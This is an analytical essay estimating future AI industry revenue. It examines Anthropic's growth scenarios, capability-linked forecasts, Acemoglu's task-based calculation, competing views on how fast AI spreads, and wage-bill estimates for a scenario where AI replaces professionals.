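The $193 billion figure isn't a lower limit either, because it uses the slowest growth rate in Anthropic's short record, and growth could slow further. A middle case assumes the company keeps adding $5.4 billion every quarter.

| Quarterly growth after September 2026 | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Final quarter at a full-year pace |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a third of its previous rate each quarter | $82 billion | $84 billion |
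| Adds $5.4 billion each quarter | $122 billion | $154 billion |
| Stays at 47% | $194 billion | $314 billion |

The middle case also matches the most recent data. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, gives run rates of $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October, up about 23% in three months. Four quarters of 25% growth would also bring in $122 billion.

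The range of $82 billion to $193 billion for the coming year affects the projection for every later year. Cape Fear Advisors combined it with different growth rates for the following decade, from Microsoft's pace to Amazon's, and found that revenue ten years out varied by a factor of five. The coming year's range accounts for a factor of about 2.4, and the different growth rates for the remaining factor of just over two.

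The slowdown also shows that the slower path to 2030 isn't especially cautious. That path requires a combined run rate of $300 billion in late 2027. If Anthropic kept adding $5.4 billion a quarter, it would reach about $176 billion by then, and OpenAI would have to grow about 2.5-fold to supply the rest. Together, the two companies added about $26 billion of run rate in the three months to October, a pace of roughly $100 billion a year. Growing from $150 billion at that constant pace, they would reach only $550 billion in late 2030.

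### Better models or wider use

Revenue can grow because models improve and customers give them more work, or because more people start using abilities the models already have. Growth from better models can last as long as the models keep improving. Wider use could keep adding revenue for some years after progress stopped, but that growth slows once most of the likely customers have signed up.

Over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released since the start of April. At first glance, this suggests that most of the company's income depends on constantly improving its models.

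Anthropic's customers switch to new models quickly. All of the company's $4.73 billion of revenue in the first quarter came from models released before April. By the third quarter, those older models brought in less than 20% of the quarter's $17 billion, or under $3.4 billion. Customers had cut their quarterly spending on them by at least $1.3 billion while their total spending more than tripled. A company whose customers switch this fast would probably lose many of them if it stopped releasing models while its rivals continued.

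But we can't tell from the figure why total spending grew. For example, two companies might each have 100 customers paying $1 a month for an old model. Company A releases a much better model, and every customer switches and pays $3 a month because the new model can do more of their work. Company B releases a barely better model at the same price as its old one. All its customers switch, and it gains 200 new customers who heard about AI from colleagues and would have bought the old model too. Both companies now earn $300 a month, all from the new model, but only A grew because its model was better.

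Anthropic also introduced some of its price cuts with new versions, so a customer might have switched to save money rather than to get a more capable model.

The timing of growth is better evidence. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. Companies had already known about AI for years, so a sudden rise in awareness probably doesn't explain the jump. OpenAI's revenue also rose sharply after it released ChatGPT. It earned $28 million in 2022, when its main product was access to GPT-3, and was earning $1 billion a year by some point in 2023.

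This account doesn't fully explain the third quarter of 2026, when growth slowed even though Anthropic kept releasing models and customers moved to them. If Mowshowitz is right about the cause, a single company's growth depends on whether its models are better than its competitors'. Improvements that every company matches give none of them an advantage, though they might still expand the whole market.

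Over the year to September 2026, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic grew about 12.5-fold, from more than 950 to more than 11,900, while quarterly revenue grew 12.3-fold. This is weaker evidence of wider use than it seems, because existing customers can enter the group by spending more. A firm that spent $40,000 last year and $120,000 this year adds one to the count, and it may have tripled its spending because the models got better.

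Data on customers who joined at the same time would help separate the causes. If firms that signed up in early 2025 raised their spending sharply after each release and held it steady in between, better models would be the likely cause. If their spending rose smoothly regardless of what Anthropic released, gradual adoption inside each firm would explain more of the increase. A long gap between major releases at every leading company would help even more, but there hasn't been one yet.

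### Growth as a series of S-curves

The two causes also work together, because a better model creates uses that take years to spread. Sales of a new product often follow an S-curve, growing slowly in dollar terms at first, then quickly, then leveling off near a ceiling. In You and Bye's description, long periods of growth are S-curves stacked on top of each other. ChatGPT began one, and growth slowed to a tripling in 2024 after the first rush. Coding agents began another in late 2025. More could begin when AI can carry out large projects or automate office work far beyond programming. Total revenue keeps growing fast only if a new curve starts before the last one flattens.

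The standard formula for an S-curve, the logistic, shows why this defeats simple extrapolation:

growth rate = g × (1 − R/K)

R is current revenue, K is the ceiling and g is the initial growth rate. Growth is at 99% of its initial rate when revenue is 1% of the ceiling, and at half its initial rate when revenue reaches half the ceiling. A company with revenue far below the ceiling therefore sees an almost constant growth rate, whatever the ceiling turns out to be.

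Suppose that revenue is $150 billion now and would triple every year if there were no ceiling. With a ceiling of $1 trillion, the formula gives $346 billion after one year. With a ceiling of $10 trillion, it gives $437 billion. A ceiling ten times higher therefore raises next year's revenue by only about a quarter, which is well within the disagreements over how to measure revenue today. After four years, revenue is $935 billion with the lower ceiling and $5.5 trillion with the higher one.

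A forecaster therefore can't estimate the ceiling from revenue data until growth has slowed. Even then, the slowdown might only mean that one curve is flattening before another begins. AI revenue growth slowed after ChatGPT's launch and then sped up in the two years after 2024, though in 2024 someone could reasonably have taken the slowdown as a sign that revenue was maturing. Estimating the ceiling requires a different kind of evidence, such as how much work AI can do and what buyers would pay for it.

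### Linking revenue to capability

The AI Futures Project tries to improve on extrapolation by tying revenue to what AI can do instead of to the calendar. In a 2026 update to its model, AI Futures Project measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on this index, which gives a simple rule:

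future revenue = present revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

The best models currently gain about 15 points a year, so the rule implies that revenue grows tenfold each year. If progress slowed to 7.5 points a year, revenue would grow 3.2-fold a year. Unlike a trend based on dates, the rule can therefore account for changes in the pace of progress, such as a slowdown caused by a shortage of computing capacity or an acceleration caused by AI speeding up AI research.

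The group mainly uses the rule in reverse, to predict when AI will automate coding. It defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group guesses how much the leading company would be earning when it first has such a system, works out how capable AI must be for revenue to reach that level, and uses the rest of the model to estimate the date. In the model, automating coding speeds up AI research, which makes capability, and therefore revenue, grow faster.

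The group estimates that date from revenue, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from how long a coding task AI can complete. The three estimates are similar, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. It gives the most weight to the programmer speed-up, because the speed-up that would correspond to full automation is easier to judge than the corresponding revenue. One forecaster reports that the model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but he lowers this to 60% because he thinks the model is overconfident.

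The rule has several weaknesses as a revenue forecast. The group points out that it ignores changes in profit margins and in how much computing capacity companies devote to customers. It also tracks only the leading company. Tenfold yearly growth matches Anthropic's recent record, which includes the customers it won while catching up with OpenAI. The two companies' combined revenue grew only 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, so a rule fitted to both would be much less steep.

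The forecasters expect growth to slow, and they assume a current rate of 5 to 7 times a year instead of 10. Applied to Anthropic's October run rate, that gives $405 billion to $567 billion in October 2027. Even the assumed rate looks high after the third quarter, when growth was 47%. If growth stayed at 47% a quarter, the run rate would reach about $375 billion by the same date.

Between 2023 and 2026, models improved steadily while more people learned to use them, so revenue rose along with both. The rule also fits revenue to capability alone, which credits all the growth to better models. If the index stopped rising tomorrow, the rule would predict no further growth, whereas You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while as use spread.

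## Estimating revenue if today's systems spread over a decade

Past revenue can't show where growth will level off, so an estimate for the diffusion scenario has to start from how many customers would pay or how much work today's AI can do. For 2036, the customer method gives roughly $310 billion to $1.2 trillion a year, and the task method gives a similar range of $480 billion to $1.4 trillion, if its inputs fit the systems of 2026. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 calculation, the best-known one based on tasks, implies much less, but the industry already earns close to the maximum possible under his inputs.

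### Counting customers

In its latest quarter, OpenAI's consumer business brought in revenue at an annual rate of a little under $20 billion, equivalent to about 80 million subscribers paying $20 a month. Netflix had just over 300 million paying households at the end of 2024, so 150 million to 500 million subscribers across all AI companies is a reasonable range for 2036.

AI companies still earn little from advertising. OpenAI says its advertising business has reached a run rate of $1 billion, according to Ramp's *Business spend signals*. Meta earned about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising, or almost $60 for each of its roughly 3.5 billion daily users. AI companies might earn $10 to $40 a year from each free user.

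The usual way to estimate revenue from workers is to multiply the number of paid seats by a monthly price. For example, 300 million workers at $50 a month would bring in $180 billion a year, and one billion at $30 would bring in $360 billion. In January 2026, Microsoft reported about 450 million paid business seats for its office software and 15 million for Copilot, the AI assistant that works inside it. Sales of 300 million AI seats would equal two-thirds of the office software seats that Microsoft took decades to sell. To reach a billion, AI companies would have to sell to many workers in countries where $30 a month is a large expense.

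Metered use by agents comes on top of the seats. All the ranges below are illustrations.

| Income | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | 150 million at $15 a month: $27 billion | 500 million at $20 a month: $120 billion |
| Advertising | 1 billion users at $10 a year: $10 billion | 3 billion users at $40 a year: $120 billion |
| Workers' seats | 300 million at $50 a month: $180 billion | 1 billion at $30 a month: $360 billion |
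| Usage fees for agents | 20 million heavy users at $400 a month: $96 billion | 60 million heavy users at $800 a month: $576 billion |
| Total | $313 billion | $1.18 trillion |

Application firms would sell some of these seats and keep part of the money. If they sold half the seats and passed on 40 cents of each dollar to the AI companies, the low total would fall by $54 billion and the high total by $108 billion.

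### Why seat prices don't describe agents

A single price per seat works only if most workers use similar amounts of AI. With chatbots, their use was fairly similar because people had to read each answer and type the next request. Agents need much less attention. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single request from a person. One worker can therefore start far more work than before, and the AI company pays for the computing each time.

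American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in early September 2026. At that price, $50 buys about 74 million tokens, and an engineer whose agents used a billion tokens a month would use $680 worth. A company that sold that engineer an unlimited seat for $50 would lose money, so sellers limit what a seat includes and charge for the rest.

The price comes from Ramp, a US company that sells corporate cards and expense software and tracks what its customers spend on AI. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, and that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Among companies that buy AI inside other software, those that pay by usage spend 10.6 times as much as those that pay only for seats. Some of that gap probably exists because heavy users are more likely to choose usage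 billing.

Spending per employee varies enormously. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, gives these monthly figures for October:

| Firms in Ramp's data | AI spending per employee per month | The same for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $10,200 | $122,400 |
| Top 10% | $801 | $9,612 |
| Median firm | $16.32 | $196 |

Suppose that only 1% of the 300 million workers in the low case were at firms that spent as much on AI as the top 1%. Their employers would spend $367 billion a year on AI for those three million people, twice as much as all 300 million seats would bring in. This is an extreme example. Ramp counts rented GPU servers as AI spending, and that money goes to cloud firms. Many of the biggest spenders are also technology companies backed by venture capital, which ordinary employers may never resemble.

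The result still depends heavily on a small number of users. The $800 in the table is about what the top tenth of firms spend per employee, and the $400 is about half that. The number of heavy users is harder to judge. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and the world has more than 30 million professional software developers. The low case therefore covers only some programmers, while the high case assumes that tens of millions of people in other jobs also use agents heavily.

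Usage also tends to rise with pay, which gives some support to estimates built on wages. Anthropic matched work conversations to occupations and found that conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third. There are large exceptions, such as pharmacists, who earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, though conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

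### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates how much AI would raise productivity over ten years. It uses Hulten's theorem, which holds that a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the percentage saved times that part's share of the economy. If an activity makes up 5% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.5%.

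| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | Ratings of tasks from 2023 |
| Share of those profitable to automate within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | Two experiments from 2023 |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 57% | Industry data |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiplying the exposed share by the profitable share gives the tasks that AI will affect: 19.9% × 23% = 4.6%.
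2. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so a 27% saving on labour lowers the total cost by 27% × 57% = 15.4%.
3. The productivity gain over the decade is 4.6% × 15.4% = 0.71%.

Acemoglu then lowered the result to a little over 0.5%, because the experiments tested tasks that AI can learn easily and some later gains would have to come from harder ones.

The formula W × s × a × p converts the same inputs into revenue. World labour income is about $60 trillion, and 4.6% of it is $2.75 trillion. A 27% saving on that is about $740 billion a year. If sellers received 10% to 30% of the saving, AI revenue would be $74 billion to $222 billion a year, or about 3 to 8 cents for each dollar of the $2.75 trillion. The sellers' share is an assumption, and competition could lower it. The estimate is also too high because it applies American exposure rates to the whole world, and poorer countries have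 fewer office jobs.

The generative AI industry's revenue was already approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, two years after Acemoglu published his estimate. A forecast of 2036 revenue based on his inputs would be right only if the industry stopped growing almost immediately. He could still be right about productivity, because firms may be paying for AI before they benefit from it, and consumers pay for uses that his calculation omits.

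### Which inputs are out of date

The 23% figure is the most outdated. It is based on computer vision systems, which firms often had to build separately for each task, so many tasks were too small to justify the cost. A general model can do thousands of tasks without a separate development project for each. Firms still have to connect it to their data and check its work, but the development cost that ruled out small tasks is much lower.

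The 27% saving is also old, since it averages a 40% saving in a writing experiment and a 14% improvement in customer support, both with early models. IDC's *The $22.5 Trillion AI Opportunity* (2026) puts the time saved on routine coding and documentation at up to 70%. Those tasks are the most favourable kind of work, so applying 70% to all work would overstate the saving.

The exposed share is harder to update. In Anthropic's survey, over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. But they were all regular Claude users, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. In a 2026 working paper, Verschuere and Cameron estimated that AI could eventually complete 12% of the work in construction, 68% in information, technology and finance, and 75% in customer service.

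To illustrate with newer inputs, suppose 40% of work is exposed to AI, half of that is profitable to automate or assist, and AI saves 40% of that work's labour cost. AI would then affect work worth $12 trillion in wages and save $4.8 trillion a year. If AI sellers received 10% to 30% of the saving, they would earn $480 billion to $1.44 trillion a year. The productivity gain would be about 4.6% over the decade, more than six times Acemoglu's.

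Other economists have made similar changes. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different inputs. Their middle estimate was a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly what Acemoglu expects over the whole decade.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a much larger gain of almost 20% over ten years. It multiplies the 19.9% share of tasks exposed to AI by a productivity boost of 175.1% and the 57% labour share. However, the formula needs a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%, rather than a productivity boost. A worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 36% of the original time, so the saving is 64%. Using 64% lowers the result to about 7%. The calculation also omits Acemoglu's estimate that only 23% of exposed tasks are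 profitable to automate, and including it lowers the result to 1.7%. The 175% also includes five years of further model progress, which the diffusion scenario excludes.

### Objections to the task method

Acemoglu's critics also object to what he leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* lists the four ways he says AI could affect productivity: it can take over tasks that people do, help people with the tasks they keep, improve tasks that machines already do, and create new tasks. His 0.71% figure covers only the first two. A logistics firm that already plans its routes by computer, for example, might pay for AI that plans them better, even though this wouldn't reduce its labour costs.

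Acemoglu replies that some new tasks may harm society, such as designing systems that manipulate people online. That is a good reason to leave them out of an estimate of productivity or welfare, but an estimate of revenue should still include them because AI companies are paid for harmful tasks too.

Acemoglu has kept to his main conclusion. In a July 2026 essay, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he expects AI to be able to fully replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years. He notes that several studies found no significant rise in productivity at firms that adopted AI. He also points to the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers gained little from the technology for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor market targeting and compatibility problems.

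Verschuere and Cameron read the data differently and find that productivity in the US industries most exposed to AI has risen 11 percentage points since before 2022, and that these industries produce $642 billion more than their earlier trend implied. But a comparison between industries can't fully separate the effects of AI from those of other changes, such as the hiring cuts that followed the pandemic boom in technology. Verschuere and Cameron disclose that they work for a trading firm that may hold positions in AI companies for its own account.

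Even if Acemoglu is right about full replacement, AI companies could still earn a lot from assistance.

### How fast the spread could be

Both methods estimate what AI companies would earn once adoption was well advanced. How close they get by 2036 depends on where adoption is now and how long it takes. If revenue starts at 10% of its ceiling and follows a standard S-curve, the share of the ceiling that it reaches after t years is

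share = 1 ÷ (1 + 9 × 81^(−t/T))

where T is the number of years it takes to get from 10% to 90%. The table shows the result after ten years for a hypothetical industry that earns $100 billion now and has a ceiling of $1 trillion. AI Frontiers' figures for computerisation and electrification serve as values of T.

| Time from 10% to 90% | Share of the ceiling in 2036 | Revenue in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
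| 10 years | 90% | $900 billion |
| 20 years, like computerisation | 50% | $500 billion |
| 40 years, like electrification | 25% | $250 billion |

If AI spread as slowly as electricity, revenue in 2036 would be less than a third of what the ten-year assumption gives, even with the same technology and eventual customers.

Electricity spread slowly because factories had to reorganize to get the most from it. Power stations were selling current in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery around 1900, and about half by 1920. Early adopters often replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old layout. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work.

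Personal computers also spread slowly. About 8% of American households had one in 1984 and 51% in 2000. Many firms bought computers well before they redesigned their work to use them.

Cloud software is the closest commercial comparison, because customers can start using it without building anything. Salesforce, one of the first companies to sell business software over the internet, was founded in 1999. The research firm Gartner expected worldwide spending on cloud software to reach about $300 billion in 2025. Generative AI reached nearly two-thirds of that amount less than four years after ChatGPT appeared.

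Several things could still slow AI down:

- **Reorganisation.** Faster drafting doesn't help much if each draft then waits a week for approval. Verschuere and Cameron apply Amdahl's law, which limits the speed-up of a process by the part that stays slow. If people must still do a fifth of a job, the whole job can become at most five times faster. In construction, where AI could complete 12% of the work, the limit is only about 1.14 times.
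- **Integration.** An agent that handles insurance claims needs access to the firm's records, permission to change them and a way to pass on difficult cases.
- **Liability and regulation.** AI Frontiers gives the example of medical images. A hospital that uses AI to read them has to deal with rules for medical devices, malpractice law, insurers' payment codes and professional licensing boards.
- **Trust.** If a manager has to check every line of an AI's work, the firm saves little until she feels safe checking less.

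### What firms use and pay for now

Estimates of current AI adoption range from below 10% to nearly 90%. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that they measure different things. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. More than a third of them worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. An organisation counted as using AI if just one team used it regularly. AI Frontiers cites US Census Bureau data that put AI use below 10% in most sectors.

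Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. By that measure, 56.8% of Ramp's customers had adopted AI in October 2026, one percentage point more than in September. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes this as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's customers are probably quicker than most to buy new software.

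In the diffusion scenario, much of the growth would have to come from existing customers spending more. The United States has about 135 million private-sector employees. If their employers all spent as much on AI per employee as Ramp's median firm, the total would be $26 billion a year, compared with $1.3 trillion if they all spent as much as firms in the top tenth.

Spending shows some sign of moving in that direction. The median was $11.38 a month in June and had risen 43% by October (Dina, 2026, *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*). That is fast growth, but from a very low base, and spending would have to grow 49-fold from its October level to reach $801.

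In September 2026, several reports described a fall in business spending on AI, based on Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). It found that monthly spending per employee among the top 1% of firms fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Fortune (2026) noted that this group supplies about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. The average price of a million tokens had also fallen 41% since March, from $1.15 to 68 cents, so customers would have to use 69% more tokens than in March to spend the same amount.

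The August fall was weak evidence of a lasting decline. Ramp pointed out that many engineers take holidays that month, that the top 1% is a small and volatile group, and that later transactions had already raised its July figure. By October the top 1% were spending $10,200, far more than before the fall. But growth since then has been slow. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending rose 1.65% in October and spending on models rose 0.6% in November. Spending per employee fell in all three groups in November, possibly because of Thanksgiving.

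Ramp's customers are not a reliable guide to the whole market. Their spending on Anthropic's tokens rose only 0.5% in October, while Anthropic's revenue run rate rose about 14%. Large companies that buy through cloud platforms and customers outside the United States may account for much of the difference.

The data are more useful for showing how spending changes within a firm. In a typical firm's first year with AI, spending grows 23.6% a month, which multiplies it almost 13-fold over the year. By the eighteenth month, growth has slowed to 6.8% a month, a rate that would multiply spending about 2.2-fold in a year. This slowdown fits an S-curve, although price cuts also lower the later figures.

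### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out this case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and a later guide to it. They expect AI to have profound effects, as electricity did, but over decades. In their account, a new ability has to pass through four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. In Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, the first three stages run from language models to AI code editors to individuals who build simple apps with them. Better models mainly speed up the first stage, so the delays in the others remain.

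Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people mistake access for use. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% in a year. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

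They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't causing delays. Earlier software has already made many routine steps fast, and the remaining delays often come from rules or the need for agreement. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

Some of this evidence has weakened since 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, so a single product change removed that barrier. The doctors' figures predate most of the growth in agents.

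They also suggest that in law and scientific research, AI can feed an arms race in which everyone produces more and society gains little. AI companies would still earn revenue from it. If two law firms each use AI to write longer briefs against the other, neither client is better off, but the AI company collects fees from both firms.

Data on when businesses use AI also support a slower spread. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that token use follows the working week. Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. He and Kharazian conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI work. Agents could still be working alone for hours during the week, and a customer service agent would be less busy on Sundays if customers were too. But if usage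 depends on employees' attention, it will grow only as fast as people learn to manage more agents.

### The case for fast diffusion

Those who expect faster adoption can point to the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which has grown about 60-fold since the start of 2024. Unlike electricity and personal computers, AI didn't require customers to buy new machines or rebuild offices. An employer with internet access can start using a new model the day it is released.

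AI may also reduce some obstacles to its own adoption. AI Frontiers suggests AI could automate compliance work and speed up applications for regulatory approval. An agent can write the code that connects it to a company's old database, a job that once took a team of consultants.

Use has started to spread beyond programming. In October, customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian doubts that customer support alone can produce another surge in revenue, because the work can often run on cheaper models. He also says in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) that AI companies still have no product outside coding that meaningfully raises productivity for most office workers.

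*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that AI must therefore follow the path of earlier technologies. Adoption that starts slowly can still speed up later, since every S-curve begins slowly. Without more capable models, though, the faster spread would have to come from better products and from employers copying one another.

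The evidence suggests that many firms start paying for AI within months, but few outside software have changed their work enough to spend heavily on it. A ten-year spread therefore looks plausible for coding and customer service, but optimistic for medicine, law and government.

### If progress stopped

You and Bye go further and argue that AI could become a trillion-dollar industry even if models stopped improving. They say that if models keep getting better and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually reach $1 trillion even if models stop improving that month.

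You and Bye reason that revenue at the time of a freeze would come from customers who had only begun to use the latest models. Other firms would adopt them later, and existing customers would find more uses. They don't calculate how much growth this would bring, so the trillion reflects their judgment of how much adoption would still be to come.

Once OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $300 billion, the whole industry would need only modest growth to reach $1 trillion. In August 2026, the industry earned about 1.9 times as much as the two companies combined. If that ratio held, the industry would already be earning about $570 billion at that point and would need to grow by 75%. The two companies alone would have to increase their revenue 3.3-fold to reach $1 trillion.

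The condition is harder to meet. At their pace in the three months to October, the two companies would reach only about $220 billion by the end of August 2027. In the diffusion scenario, progress also stops in late 2026, when they earn about $131 billion. A 3.3-fold rise from that level would bring them to about $440 billion, and the whole industry to more than $800 billion if the ratio of its revenue to theirs stayed the same.

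A freeze would also make it easier for rivals to catch up, and they could then force prices down. In that case use could keep spreading for years while revenue barely grew.

### Published forecasts

Market forecasts are hard to compare because they start from different totals. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* lists four figures for 2025 that differ by a factor of 40:

- The investment firm Menlo Ventures counted $37 billion of spending on generative AI by US businesses.
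- Adding up the run rates that AI sellers disclosed gave $100 billion to $135 billion worldwide.
- IDC, a market research firm, counted $307 billion of spending on AI solutions.
- Gartner counted $1.478 trillion of AI spending of all kinds.

At 20% growth a year, the lowest and highest of these figures would lead to forecasts for 2035 that are almost $9 trillion apart.

The forecasts below all depend mainly on wider use of AI, although only You and Bye explicitly assume that progress stops.

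| Forecast | Published | Yearly amount | What it counts | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | $220 billion, no date | What sellers could earn from remote work | AI makes a fifth of the world economy 10% more productive, and sellers keep a tenth of the gain |
| Verschuere and Cameron | 2026 | $500 billion to $700 billion in the long run | Revenue of the AI industry | Each sector has a fixed limit on automation, and adoption follows an S-curve |
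| You and Bye | August 2026 | $1 trillion, eventually | Revenue of the AI industry | OpenAI and Anthropic pass $300 billion before progress stops |
| Bain | September 2026 | $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion by 2031 | Revenue from existing AI products | No income from new kinds of product |
| IDC | June 2026 | About $6.7 trillion in 2031 | Economic value, including effects on suppliers and household spending | Adoption continues at its current rate and firms see measurable results |

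Verschuere and Cameron's forecast fits the diffusion scenario best, because it assumes that physical work, regulation and personal relationships limit automation, and that better AI models don't raise those limits. Their revenue figure equals 25% to 35% of the $2 trillion they expect AI to add to US output. The forecast covers only the American economy, so sales in other countries would probably add to this figure.

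IDC's estimate is the least comparable. It totals $22.5 trillion for 2025 to 2031, with a range of $18.1 trillion to $24.5 trillion, and only part of that is money customers pay for AI. At IDC's stated growth rate of 35.6% a year, the total works out to about $1.1 trillion in 2025 and $6.7 trillion in 2031.

Bain's forecast requires the fastest growth, with industry revenue rising 43% to 55% a year from its August 2026 level. The 1.65% rise among Ramp's customers in October amounts to about 22% a year, while Anthropic's run rate grew by more than half that much in October alone.

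## Estimating revenue if AI replaces skilled professionals

In the substitution scenario, buyers pay AI companies for finished work, so the estimate starts from what employers now pay people to do that work. If AI did half of the world's knowledge work, AI companies might earn between about $600 billion and $4 trillion a year. The low end overlaps with the estimates for today's systems because AI that can replace professionals might also be very cheap.

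### The $40 trillion wage bill

In its registration statement, Anthropic valued the work knowledge workers did in 2025 at more than $40 trillion, measured by their wages worldwide. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* (2026) notes that this is higher than the figure SpaceX gave investors earlier in the year.

In the formula, the $40 trillion is W on its own, before s, a and p reduce it.

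People who described Anthropic's plans to the Wall Street Journal gave the figure of more than $30 trillion two months earlier. It was so large because it counted human labour rather than spending on software, according to Dina's *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (2026). Anthropic still had not published its method in mid-September, according to *Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (2026) by 第一财经, a Chinese business news outlet.

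The two figures may measure slightly different things. The earlier one reportedly covered the work that AI models could complete, while the later one covers all knowledge workers' wages. If both are right, AI could do up to three-quarters of knowledge work. But Anthropic may have revised a single estimate, since $40 trillion is also "more than $30 trillion".

Data on labour income suggest that $40 trillion is too high. It is two-thirds of the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn. In the United States, total wages came to about $10.5 trillion in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. About half went to managers and to people in finance, computing, engineering, science, law, education, the media and office administration. Adding doctors, nurses, other clinicians and everyone in sales brings the share to about two-thirds.

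Anthropic's figure therefore fits the data only if nurses and shop assistants count as knowledge workers and the rest of the world has the same mix of jobs as the United States. Poorer countries have more farmers, drivers and street traders, so the true share is lower. Half of the world's $60 trillion in labour income would be $30 trillion, and adjusting for poorer countries' mix of jobs lowers that to perhaps $25 trillion. Even that may be too high, because the $60 trillion includes pension contributions and other benefits as well as wages.

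### From the wage bill to revenue

The table applies the formula to Anthropic's wage bill and to the lower one. The share of the work that AI does is s × a.

| Share of the work AI does | Price ratio | Revenue on $40 trillion | Revenue on $25 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | $0.8 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| 50% | 0.2 | $4 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 50% | 0.05 | $1 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
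| 50% | 0.01 | $0.2 trillion | $0.13 trillion |

In the first three rows, the share of the work affects revenue most, because it varies by a factor of five while the price ratio varies by a factor of four. But the share can't exceed 100%, so raising it from 50% can at most double revenue. The price ratio could fall much further. If AI companies charged one cent per dollar of wages, AI could do half of all knowledge work while the companies earned little more than they do today. The price ratio is therefore the most important assumption once AI can do most of the work. The dispute over the wage bill changes revenue by a factor of only 1.6.

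The price of AI also affects the share of work it does, because buyers tend to hand over more when it is cheaper. AI companies would earn similar revenue from doing 10% of the work at 20 cents per dollar as from doing 50% at 5 cents, but the second would affect five times as many jobs.

Ivezic (2026), in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, does a similar calculation in reverse. He starts from the $2.5 trillion a year in revenue he thinks AI firms need to justify current spending, and calculates that it represents 25 million or 250 million jobs, depending on how much of AI's value the sellers keep. That is $100,000 or $10,000 of revenue per job.

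One check on the 50% share comes from Anthropic's economists, who have modelled three futures for the United States. In the middle one, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own. Nolan notes that employers in this future don't yet use AI for everything it can do. This 50% is therefore a value for s, and the formula still needs a value for a. If employers used AI for half of what it could do, it would do 25% of the work, and the $4 trillion in the table would fall to $2 trillion.

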